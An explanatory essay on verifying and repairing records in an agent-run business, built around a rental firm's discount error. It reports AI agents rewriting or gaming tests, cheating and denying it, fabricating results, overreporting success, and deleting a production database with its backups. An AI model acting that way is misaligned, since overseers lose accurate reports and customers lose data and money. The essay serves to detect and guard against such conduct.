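Meta therefore uses two kinds of test. Scheduled scans run for minutes while a machine is out of service for maintenance. Live tests run for a fraction of a second alongside the machine's normal work. When Meta (2022) compared the two, it scanned each machine about every 180 days. Live tests found 70% of the faults within 15 days, whereas scans took about six months to find the same ones. But another 23% turned up only in scans, and the remaining 7% only in live tests. By 2025, Meta was scanning machines every 45 to 60 days.

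For the rental firm, this supports combining quick automatic checks on every invoice with a slower, more thorough comparison of a few contracts. The quick checks limit the damage from common errors, and the comparison finds errors that the quick checks can't detect.

Testing also has to continue after a machine passes. In one experiment at Meta, Dixit and colleagues ran the same calculation on a device every day for six months before it gave a wrong answer. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 faulty graphics processors that ByteDance used to train AI models. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before the processors entered service, and 40% appeared about a year later.

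Realistic work makes a better test than artificial exercises. ByteDance's standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the faulty processors, so its engineers now repeat the exact training step that went wrong and compare the results with those of healthy machines. Checking intermediate results also helps. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) had programs repeat individual instructions and compare the two results. This exposed 39% more faulty servers than checking only the programs' final output, partly because a later step can hide an error, for instance by multiplying it by zero. The rental firm has a similar reason to check the discount on each invoice as well as the month's revenue.

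People find many faults by investigating odd events rather than by running planned tests. For one type of server at Google, tests before deployment found 12% of the faulty machines, later tests found 29%, investigations of crashes and other suspicious signals found 49%, and checks built into important services found the last 10%. Each figure counts only machines that the earlier methods had missed. When Google flagged cores because crashes clustered on them, more than 70% turned out to corrupt data.

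The rental firm could look for clusters among its customers' complaints. One customer who pays €225 on an invoice for €249.75 looks like a late payer. If five customers do so in one month and all have discount contracts, someone should check the billing program.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

Data centers also protect stored data with checksums, which are short fingerprints like the hashes in an audit trail. In an end-to-end check, the program that creates the data calculates a checksum, and the program that finally uses it calculates the checksum again. A mismatch means that something altered the data in between. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a study of 1.53 million disk drives that recorded over 400,000 mismatches in 41 months. The disk controllers missed 30,000 of these, which the operator found only by regularly rereading all the stored data. Records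 that nobody uses, such as old files or contracts that have been dormant for a year, need a scheduled check too.

But like a hash chain, a checksum can't show that the data was right when it was written. The rental firm's agent wrote 0.10 into the discount field on purpose. The checksum will match each time the billing program reads the field, and the customer will still pay €249.75.

Hardware tests also depend on knowing the right answer. Any healthy processor can confirm that 3 × 5 is 15, and ByteDance could compare machines only after making its training software give identical results from identical inputs. But two runs of an agent can differ when neither is wrong. Checking a result on a second processor usually works because two chips are unlikely to have the same defect, whereas two copies of one model have all the same weaknesses and can agree because both misread the instruction.

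Checking on the same machine can also fail. The Google engineers found a core that encrypted data wrongly and then made the matching mistake when decrypting it, so the data came back intact on that core but was gibberish when decrypted on any other. Converting the rental firm's discounts to fractions and back would give similarly false reassurance.

Some errors in business systems persist the way a faulty chip's do. Mitra and colleagues argue that because a faulty chip keeps making errors, an operator can check it from time to time and still catch it eventually. The same applies to a faulty billing program, which produces new wrong invoices every month. But an agent's single slip, such as one misrecorded return, leaves one wrong record among thousands and produces no new errors for the firm to catch.

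### Setting the interval for each check

A check that runs every T days and never misses will find an error T/2 days after it appears, on average. If the check has only a probability s of catching the error each time, every miss adds another T days:

average delay = T × (1/s − 1/2)

The delay is about half the interval when the chance of success is 95%, and one and a half times the interval when the chance is 50%.

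More frequent checks shorten the delay but take up more staff time. Let c be the cost of one check, e the number of new errors per day, and L the loss that each error causes per day until someone finds it. For a check that seldom misses, the total cost per day is:

c/T + e × L × T/2

This is lowest when:

T = √(2c / (e × L))

The table applies the formula to the rental firm, with staff time at €40 an hour. The error rates and most of the losses are invented, but the first row uses the loss from the discount error, which costs customers an average of €264 a day.

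| Check | Cost of one check | New errors | Loss per error per day | Best interval | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare 36 invoices with signed contracts | €72 | 1 a year | €264 | 14 days | Every monthly billing run |
| Match bank payments to open invoices | €10 | 2 a month | €5, from wrong reminders | 8 days | Weekly |
| Count the machines in the yard | €300 | 1 a week | €8, from an idle machine | 23 days | Every three weeks |
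| Confirm a sample of customers' phone numbers | €80 | 2 a month | €0.10 | 155 days | Twice a year |

For the contract sample, the formula gives a checking interval of two weeks, but the billing program runs once a month. The loss comes all at once when the invoices go out, so a mid-month check would gain little. The best time to check is after the program calculates the invoices and before the firm sends them. The same applies to other actions that are hard to reverse, such as filing a tax return or making a large payment.

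Fully automatic checks, such as counting the customers at each discount rate, cost almost nothing. The firm can therefore do them with every billing run and after every relevant change, as long as staff can keep up with the false alarms.

Rough estimates are good enough for the rest. Because of the square root, a fourfold error in the estimated error rate changes the interval only by a factor of two, and an interval twice or half the ideal length raises the total cost by 25%. The formula is less suitable for rare errors that could ruin the firm, because it treats them as an average daily expense. For those, the firm should decide on the longest delay it could survive and check at least that often.

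Errors are more likely after a new model takes over the agents' work or an agent restructures the billing program. When either happens, the firm should run the relevant checks immediately and keep the intervals between checks short until several samples have shown no errors.

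## Making sure the checks themselves work

Any schedule for checking records depends on the checks working. In a self-maintaining system, agents write many of the checks and keep changing them, so a check can stop working. This can go unnoticed because a broken check reports no problems, which is also the result a working check gives on most days.

The rental firm's most important check compares each invoice with the confirmed terms of the signed contract. If agents maintain this check too, it can fail in four ways:

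- An agent reorganizes the nightly jobs and leaves the check off the schedule, so it never runs.
- The check fails, and an agent decides that it is out of date and changes the expected amount to €249.75.
- One agent writes both the billing program and the check, and misreads the discount the same way in both.
- The billing agent assumes that the contracts agent compares invoices with contracts, and the contracts agent assumes that the billing agent does.

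### Checks that never run

Agents can get a system running long before it has any checks. In *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web*, Nicholas Zinner (2026) recalls that Future Shock, the AI publication he runs with an AI agent, had a newsletter, thirty-five incoming feeds and no automated tests on its third day. The site had also treated GitHub's login page as a list of popular projects. A test that only checked whether the page had loaded would have passed. A check can also test nothing, as was the case for 67 checks in the assistant that Wu studied.

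The rental firm can find some of these problems by having each check report how many invoices it compared, because a check may show "passed" even if it compared none. A service that the agents can't change should then raise an alarm if the report is late or the number is wrong.

The count doesn't show whether the check would recognize a wrong invoice. To find that out, someone has to plant one. Engineers call this fault injection, and at the rental firm it could work like this:

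1. Copy last month's records and the current programs to a test system, with email and payments switched off.
2. Run the checks on the clean copy and confirm that they pass. Otherwise, an alarm that was already going off could look like a detection.
3. Introduce one fault, such as changing the discount on contract 1187 from 10 to 0.10, and write down which check should respond.
4. Start the billing program and the checks through the normal schedule, so that a missing job shows up too.
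5. Confirm that the right check fails and that the alarm reaches the person who would have to act on it.
6. Discard the copy and repeat with a different fault.

Mutation testing applies the same idea to code. A program makes many copies of the software, each with one small fault, such as a deleted line or a minus in place of a plus. It then runs the tests on every copy, or mutant. A mutant that makes at least one test fail counts as killed:

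mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that behave differently from the original

Suppose one mutant of the billing program divides the discount by 1,000 instead of 100, so a customer with a 10% discount on a €250 bill pays €247.50 instead of €225. A check that calculates the amount separately gets €225, so the mismatch kills the mutant. But if the check calls the billing program's own function, both amounts are €247.50 and the mutant survives. Mutation testing can therefore reveal that a seemingly independent check relies on the code it is supposed to test.

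The software engineer Addy Osmani includes mutation testing among the checks for software that agents build, and warns that more checks don't mean better quality. An operator can use mutation testing to tell whether a new test helps, because one that kills no additional mutants probably adds little.

To be 95% confident that a check misses fewer than one fault in ten, the firm needs to plant at least 29 faults, and the check needs to catch them all. A check that misses 10% of faults has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9²⁹). This confidence applies only to faults like the planted ones, so the firm should base those on many different past errors.

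Neither method can show that a check requires the correct result. A payroll test based on a misread instruction may kill every mutant and still require the wrong salary.

### Checks that agents rewrite

StrongDM, the access-control company that forbids human code review, found early on that its agents took shortcuts to pass tests. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) gives the example of a function that always returns "true", which is enough to pass a narrow test. He also warns that when a test is stored with the code, an agent can rewrite the test to match the code.

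How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The security startup Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In December 2026, the results ranged from almost no runs to more than half. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less often than most. Even a low rate matters to a firm whose agents make thousands of changes.

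Asking an agent whether it cheated is not enough to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

Agents also rewrite checks for good reasons. When the rental firm raises its list price to €260, a test that expects €250 has to change. The same edit can be a necessary update or the removal of a warning, so the firm has to control who makes it:

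1. Keep the important checks in a separate repository that the maintaining agents have no permission to change.
2. Run the checks from that repository, never from a copy in the agents' workspace.
3. Let agents propose new checks, but require a person to approve any change that removes a check, widens a tolerance or alters an expected value.
4. After each approved change, repeat the planted faults and confirm that the check still catches them.
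5. Protect the schedule, the list of exceptions and the alarm settings in the same way, because an agent that can't edit a check may still be able to silence it.

This takes some staff time, but far less than reviewing all 2,000 of the agents' monthly changes.

### Agents that review their own work

An agent may also miss an error because it never considered the case where the error occurs. Patel, Liao and colleagues tested this in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (November 2026), using 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, a developer's change introduced a defect and a later change fixed it, typically about three months afterwards. In one case, a new way for the testing tool Pytest to detect virtual environments (isolated software installations) passed review. Within 23 days, users reported that Pytest was collecting test files from their installed packages.

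The agent receives the project as it was before the first change, with a description of the task and no hint of the defect. The researchers then run the tests for both changes on its work. On average, 11 models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they both completed the task and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5%.

The models mostly had trouble noticing the problem. When the researchers described the defect, five of the models fixed it 91% of the time. Without the description, the same five completed the task and avoided the defect in about 20% of cases. The 11 models also did worse on defects that silently gave a wrong result (12.5%) than on those that caused an error message (18.5%). In one task, reordering the steps made the program read a list twice, but some users supplied a kind of list that is empty on the second reading. All 11 models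 missed this problem, which a one-line change would have prevented.

The researchers chose only defects that the human developers had also missed, so these results don't show that agents are worse than people. Newer models than those tested are available.

Patel and colleagues then had three models review their finished work and repair anything they found:

| Model | Task completed, without review | With self-review | Task completed and defect avoided, without review | With self-review |
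|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 69.8% | 18.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 68.4% | 24.5% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 57.1% | 17.0% | 18.4% |

Self-review prevented some defects but broke work that had been correct. Asking the agent in advance to consider unstated cases worked better for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 31.6% while its task completion rate fell by less than two points. The same request made Sonnet 5 worse on both measures. Operators who use self-review should rerun every test afterwards, because its repairs can introduce new errors.

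Reviewing an agent's work in a new session, rather than in the conversation where the agent did it, seems to help very little. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. On a score that combines missed errors and false alarms, reviewers got 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance.

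One review by the model that wrote the work and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining models. A small, cheap outside model was no better than the original.

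In tests with earlier models, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that a cheap checker's blind spot grew as the model it was checking improved. When a firm upgrades the agents that write its software, it should therefore repeat the planted-fault tests on the agents that check that software.

### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and 10% still get through. For cases in between, let p be the share that each misses and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide:

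share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this correlation for 15 models on two sets of test questions. The correlation between models from different developers averaged 0.38 on one set and 0.46 on the other. The table applies these values to the rental firm, where agents make 2,000 changes a month, 20 of which contain a silent error.

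| Correlation | Missed by both | Errors that get through each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 0.38 | 4.4% | 0.9 |
| 0.46 | 5.1% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10% | 2 |

With one checker, two errors a month get through. Adding a second would reduce that to one every five months if the two checkers missed errors independently, but only to about one a month at the measured correlations. Chen's models answered questions rather than reviewing changes to records, so the correlation for invoices could be higher or lower.

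Choosing another developer's model helps only a little. Chen found correlations of 0.40 and 0.53 between models from the same developer, only slightly higher than those between models from different developers. Adding many more models doesn't eliminate shared failures either. In a larger test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%).

Panels of AI judges have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine judges was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

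9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges provides as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. It also reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the judges' shared errors.

Future Shock's tests suggest why. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) compared the failures of 395 models on 27,842 questions. The typical pair failed together much more often than by chance, with an agreement score of 0.498 (zero would mean no more than chance). After adjustment for the difficulty of each question, the typical correlation was close to zero (−0.018). In a new test of ten models, a small shared tendency to fail remained after the adjustment. The groups of models that failed together had little to do with which companies made them.

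Difficulty alone can produce figures like those in the table. Suppose four out of five errors are easy and each checker misses 1% of them, while the fifth is hard and each misses it 46% of the time. Each checker then misses 10% overall, but both miss:

0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.46² = 4.2%

A third checker would help little if it had trouble detecting the same errors as the first two. Making those errors easier to detect would help more. An agent that reads only the database will almost never find the discount error, for example, but anyone who has the signed contract and can do simple arithmetic will find it.

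A test can also miss an error if its expected result comes from the same source as the code. Zinner (2026), in *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?*, imagines a company whose agents connect online shops to accounting software. The agents copy a published example that wrongly records sales tax as revenue, and they take the expected values for their tests from the same example. Every test passes, and the error stays in several shops' books until an accountant notices it.

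Comparing two agents' answers reveals an error only if the answers differ. The Australian research organization Gradient Institute cites a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

The rental firm can make its checkers more independent by separating them from the author:

1. Give the checker the original request, the signed contract and the finished work, but not the author's explanation or tests.
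2. Have it work out the expected amount before it sees the author's figure.
3. Use a different method as well as a different model. A short program should do the arithmetic, for example.
4. Let the checker report faults but not repair them. The author makes the repair, and all the tests run again.
5. Plant the same 100 faults for both checkers and count how many both miss. If each misses ten, independent checkers would have about one miss in common. Five in common would mean that the second checker catches only half of what the first one misses.

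Some evidence supports varying the method used for checking. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models specify the same task in two different formal languages. These pairs of specifications had a lower rate of shared mistakes than pairs written in one language (5.7% versus 10.1% on one benchmark, and 21.9% versus 25.2% on another). Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* compared agents that coordinated their search for security flaws with agents that each searched an assigned area, and the two groups found only 12 flaws in common.

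### When every agent leaves the check to another

Dividing work among agents creates a problem that a single agent doesn't have. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Each had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two targets.

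With Mythos Preview, the most capable Anthropic model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's performance when working alone or on a different task is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

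The researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and none takes charge of the whole. Across all the models, the gap on the sepsis task was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 when the analysis accounted for these three behaviors, which explained 84% of it. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

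Several obvious remedies didn't reliably work. These included having agents review each other's code, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system, and making every programmer personally responsible for the system's safety. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification for everyone, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any file.

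The study covers only Anthropic's models and measures a choice between safety and cost, so the size of the gap doesn't apply to bookkeeping. But the same gap in responsibility would explain the discount error, because one agent tested the contract program and no agent was assigned to check whether customers still received the right invoices.

The rental firm could put one agent in charge of the monthly invoices as a whole. Its specification would require every rental charge to match the signed contract. Before each billing run, the agent would test both programs together on a set of contracts and stop the run if any amount was wrong. The rental firm's lead should have no access to the protected checks, although the lead in the study could edit everything.

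### How StrongDM works without code review

StrongDM's method combines several of these remedies. McCarthy and two colleagues started the team in July 2025 with a rule against writing code by hand. The rules it published in February 2026 also forbid people to review code. According to StrongDM, people define what the software should do, the situations it has to handle and its constraints. Agents then write the code, test it and revise it until the results are good enough. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) adds that people choose the test scenarios and watch the scores. StrongDM's *Factory* explains that they also step in to correct the system as a whole.

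A scenario describes something a user does from start to finish, such as asking for access to a shared folder and receiving it. StrongDM's AI team often stores scenarios outside the code, where the agents that write the software can't see them and so can't easily write code just to pass them. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares this to hiring an outside team of testers.

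Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents itself, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. The team therefore runs it many times and has a language model judge the results:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs

StrongDM's software controls who may use services such as Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. Testing it on the real services would be slow and expensive, and some tests could do damage. StrongDM's agents therefore built copies of six services, which let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and test dangerous failures. Willison explains that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. To make the copies accurate, the team required each copy to work with the software libraries that programmers commonly use to connect to the real service. Simulated employees then use the copies and request access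 as real employees would.

McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI use. Willison objects that an extra $20,000 a month for each engineer would make the approach much less attractive.

McCarthy's central claim is that with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5, long coding jobs began to "compound correctness rather than error". Conffab's *StrongDM Software Factory* (2026) describes the accompanying chart, in which one line is multiplied by 1.01 at each step and the other by 0.99. After 100 steps, the first would reach 2.7 times its starting value and the second would fall to 0.37 times.

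The chart illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it, and McCarthy gives no defect rate or satisfaction score. In the benchmarks on repeated document edits and growing programs, quality fell as the work went on, even when the agents used later models. Those agents had no hidden scenarios to correct them, so StrongDM's results could well be better. Correctness compounds only if the checks remove errors faster than the agents add them.

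The main objection is that models built the software, the copies and much of the testing, so all three may share blind spots. If the agents misread Okta's documentation, the copy and the software can contain the same mistake, and every scenario will pass. The requirement to work with existing libraries reduces this risk, because the libraries come from outside the team. The judge is harder to defend, because in DELEGATE-52 a model often gave high ratings to documents with serious errors.

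Satisfaction is also the wrong measure for invoices. If one scenario in fifty involves a discount, the discount error would still leave satisfaction at 98%. The rental firm should keep the hidden scenarios but replace the judge with exact amounts:

1. Have a person choose 50 signed contracts, including unusual ones, and calculate what each customer should pay. At three minutes each, this takes two and a half hours.
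2. Store the contracts and amounts where the agents can't read them.
3. Before every billing run and after every change to the billing program, have a separate program calculate the 50 invoices with it and compare them with the stored amounts. A difference of one cent is a failure.
4. Tell the agents what kind of invoice was wrong, but not which contract or amount was involved.
5. Replace any scenario whose details reach the agents, since they may save them in their notes. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for a similar reason, so that they don't end up in training data.
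6. If the tests use a copy of the bank's or tax office's system, regularly send the same harmless requests to the copy and the real system. If the answers differ, correct the copy before relying on it again.

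## Finding and correcting everything an error touched

Even good checks sometimes find an error months late, and some errors are found only because someone complains. In *Fixing bugs in Event Sourcing is hard, for real?*, Dudycz (2026) starts a worked example about a hotel system with a message from support: "the price on this reservation looks wrong". By the time such a message arrives, other records usually depend on the wrong price.

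Suppose a rental customer asks in early June why an invoice is for €249.75. An agent changed the discount field on 3 March, and the firm has since sent three months of invoices. The repair has seven steps:

1. Stop the programs and agents that could spread the error.
2. Find and date the first wrong change.
3. Follow data lineage forward to the affected set, meaning every record, document and outside action that depended on the error.
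4. Choose a repair for each kind of item: restore it, reverse it or recompute it.
5. Recompute the derived data.
6. Verify the results against an external anchor.
7. Add a check that would catch this class of error.

### Finding the first wrong change and what it reached

The firm pauses the billing run, the payment reminders and any agent that repairs faults on its own. Abdelwahab warns in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the hosting company Railway, that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse. The firm also stops the job that deletes old backups and logs, because the oldest backup may be the only one from before the error. Unrelated work, such as recording returned machines, can continue.

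The customer's February invoice was for €225 and the March invoice was for €249.75, so something changed between the two billing runs. Lineage narrows the search to the invoice's inputs, and the audit trail shows a change to the discount field on 3 March.

Without lineage, the firm would have about 2,000 changes to search. It could rerun the billing on a copy of the system from halfway through the month, check the invoice, and then repeat the test within the half that contains the error. Eleven reruns are enough, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. This works only if the result switched from right to wrong once. Each rerun also needs the exact code version active at the time. *Eventsourcing Patterns* (2019) makes this point about recalculating old decisions.

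The firm should count from the date of the change, not from the first wrong invoice. If it counted from that invoice, at the end of March, it would miss a wrong price estimate that the billing program produced for a customer on 10 March.

A program can then build the affected set in rounds. It starts with the wrong values, A₀, and keeps adding whatever used them:

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ + everything that used an item in Aₖ

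The search stops when a round adds nothing new. The first round leads from the 320 discount values to 960 invoices. The next rounds reach the ledger entries and payment reminders, then the tax returns and forecasts, then the notes that agents wrote after reading those forecasts.

Some items in the set will be correct, such as the contract program's display of a 10% discount. The set can also miss copies of the wrong figures, for example in a spreadsheet that an employee exported in April. Searching all files and emails for those figures, such as 249.75 and 999,920, will find some of these copies.

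### Restoring, reversing or recomputing

| | Restore a backup | Reverse the entries | Recompute from the event log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Replace the current records with an old copy | Add new entries that cancel the wrong ones | Run the logged changes again without the error |
| Valid later work | Lost | Kept | Kept, if the log is complete |
| Requirement | A copy from before the error | The correct value for each wrong entry | The log and the right version of the code |
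| Best use | A large loss that someone notices quickly | Invoices, payments and anything outsiders have seen | Totals, reports and forecasts |

Restoring the deleted data was a suitable fix for PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses, because it was clear when the error had begun and which records it had reached. In April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, along with the backups on the same storage volume. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the founder, Jer Crane, was watching and soon received texts that systems were going down.

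PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he then helped customers rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours.

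A 48-hour window would not help the rental firm, whose error is three months old. Every nightly backup since 3 March contains the 0.10, so if the firm keeps backups for 30 days, every one it has in June contains the error. Live copies of the database are no better, because they receive corrupted data almost immediately, as the University of Washington's *Data Integrity* course notes point out. The firm will have a clean backup only if it keeps backups for longer than it takes to detect the error.

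Restoring the clean backup from 2 March would discard about 6,000 later changes, including new contracts and payments, and wouldn't return any money to customers. The firm can instead open the backup separately and compare its 320 discounts with the current ones.

Reversing keeps the later work. The firm leaves the €249.75 invoice as it is and adds a credit note for €24.75. The customer has a copy of the original invoice, so overwriting the firm's version would create a new mismatch between the two copies. Dudycz suggests that a correcting entry state its reason and link to the original, so that a later reader can see why a past figure changed.

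Restoring a field's old value is riskier, because the field may have changed again since. Suppose one customer signed an amendment in May for a 15% discount from July. A script that writes 10 into all 320 fields would erase that customer's new terms. The script should replace a value only if the field still holds what the faulty change wrote, and refer the rest to a person.

Recomputing suits figures that a program can derive again. *Event Sourcing* describes how a complete log of changes lets a system rebuild its past states and adjust them when someone corrects an old entry. The rental firm should run the calculation twice, with emails and payments switched off. The first run uses the old billing program and should reproduce €249.75 for all 960 invoices. If it doesn't, the firm has misunderstood the error or there is a second one. The next run uses the corrected program, and the difference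 gives the adjustment for each invoice:

€225 − €249.75 = −€24.75

This doesn't work for text or decisions that came from an agent. A model's output varies from run to run, the provider may have withdrawn the old version, and the files and notes the agent read have probably changed. A rerun might produce a different report even if the discount error had no effect on it. The firm should therefore treat an agent's recorded output as source data and keep it unless it depended on the error. In that case, an agent can write a new version from the corrected figures, which the firm should check like any other new work.

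### Errors that come back after a restore

Operators can also restore an agent by returning its memory and working files to an earlier point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examines how often this would help. The study covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error entered, how it spread, what evidence contradicted it and which controls could have caught it.

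Half of the errors occurred in the first 18% of the run, and the median gap between an error and the visible failure was two thirds of the run. The largest group, 42%, were wrong decisions by agents that had enough information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a result for a search the agent never ran.

For 88 of the runs, people had already marked the step they considered decisive. In 37 of these, the study placed the error's origin earlier, usually because a plan or list of facts contained the wrong assumption. Someone tracing an error should therefore also check the steps before the first obvious mistake they find.

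In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan still relied on the false belief.

Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. Likewise, the rental firm's agent had instructions to "store rates consistently", and an agent given them again may well make the same change.

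The study also estimated which controls could both detect the errors and reach the faulty state:

| Control | Runs in which it would have reached the error, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents didn't use | 70 |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 64 |
| Checking beliefs against the outside system before acting | 41 |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 38 |
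| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 |

These estimates are a model's judgments about what would have helped. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with the controls, and no person repeated the full analysis. The estimates still support giving a repair agent the signed contracts and a fixed description of the task.

In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents took no action that affected a shared or outside system, so the study can't show how often a restore leads to repeated payments. To show the danger, Wang and colleagues cite a security analysis of five agent frameworks, which demonstrated a double payment after a rollback. The restored agent has no memory of the first payment, so it pays again.

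### How operation keys prevent a second payment

A similar problem occurs when the bank makes a payment but its confirmation gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout and can't tell whether the money has left the account.

An operation key, which programmers call an idempotency key, is a unique label for one intended action. The sender includes the same key with every attempt. The receiving service carries out the action once, and if the key arrives again, it returns the original result.

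Each of the rental firm's 320 customers is owed €74.25 for the three months. Suppose the refund program stops after 200 payments and starts again from the beginning. If each refund has its own key, the payment service recognizes the first 200 and makes only the other 120. Otherwise, the program pays those 200 customers twice, which costs the firm an extra €14,850.

Idempotency keys prevent duplicate actions only if the receiving service recognizes them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) had two small open models carry out 12 business tasks and hid the confirmation that an action had been completed. Retrying without keys duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Attaching keys lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services recognized them. Those three had no duplicates.

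Stronger models rarely duplicate an action when only its confirmation is lost, but they often do when the first request is still being processed. Li (2026) tested nine recent models in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. When an action had gone through but its confirmation was missing, the six strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated it in 0.5% of cases. When the request was still in progress, they found nothing, tried again and duplicated the action in 56% of cases. Offering keys for every action reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

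The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key or changed it. When a request was still in progress and the agent retried with the original key, none of 432 retries caused a duplicate. Retrying caused a duplicate in 68% of the 56 cases where the first attempt had no key, and in both cases where the agent retried with a new key.

The firm shouldn't let an agent invent the key or compute it from the wording of the request. Wang and colleagues note that an agent may phrase a retry differently, and then the key wouldn't match. A separate program can build a key such as "refund-1187-discount-march-to-may" from the contract number and the purpose, and store it outside the agent's memory before the first attempt. The firm should also find out how long the service keeps a key, since a repair can resume days later.

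If the bank doesn't accept keys, the refund program has to wait until the bank confirms whether the first payment went through. A fixed wait may be too short. In Li's test with highly variable delays, waiting up to an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of cases. The agent's report can't replace the bank's records, because agents reported success in 90% of cases where they had duplicated something.

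### Correcting three months of invoices

Before it refunds anyone, the rental firm has to stop producing wrong invoices. The contract program and all contracts since March use fractions, so the simplest repair is to make the billing program read fractions too. A replay with the amounts from the signed contracts confirms that the new version charges €225. The firm then works through the affected set:

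| Item | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 960 invoices | €24.75 too high each | A credit note for each, with a link to the invoice |
| 320 customers | €74.25 overpaid each, €23,760 in total | One refund per customer, with an operation key |
| Ledger | Revenue €23,760 too high | Entries for the credit notes and refunds |
| Three monthly tax returns | Sales €7,920 too high in each | A correction that the firm's accountant approves |
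| Forecast for the next year | €95,040 too high | A new forecast from the corrected revenue |
| Reminders for "unpaid" €24.75 amounts | The customers owed nothing | A withdrawal and an apology |
| Agents' notes on revenue and prices | Conclusions from wrong figures | Replacement notes that explain the correction |

The total assumes that every customer paid the full invoice. Each refund is what the customer paid minus the correct amount, so a customer who paid only €225 needs a credit note but no refund. Local rules determine whether the firm amends the old tax returns or adjusts the next one. If a manager has already bought machines because of the forecast, no program can undo the purchase, but the manager should see the corrected figures before buying more.

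A repair can also damage records that were correct. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested retail agents with two customers who had the same name and zip code. When the search returned the wrong customer first, the agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. In simpler tasks, the newest models always noticed a second match if the search reported one, but they usually went ahead if it showed only the first match without warning. The refund program should find customers by contract number rather than by name.

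The agents' notes are replaced last, because an agent that read the uncorrected ledger could recreate a deleted note. The original invoices will stay in the archive after the correction, so the replacement notes should state that the March to May invoices for 320 contracts were too high and point to the credit notes.

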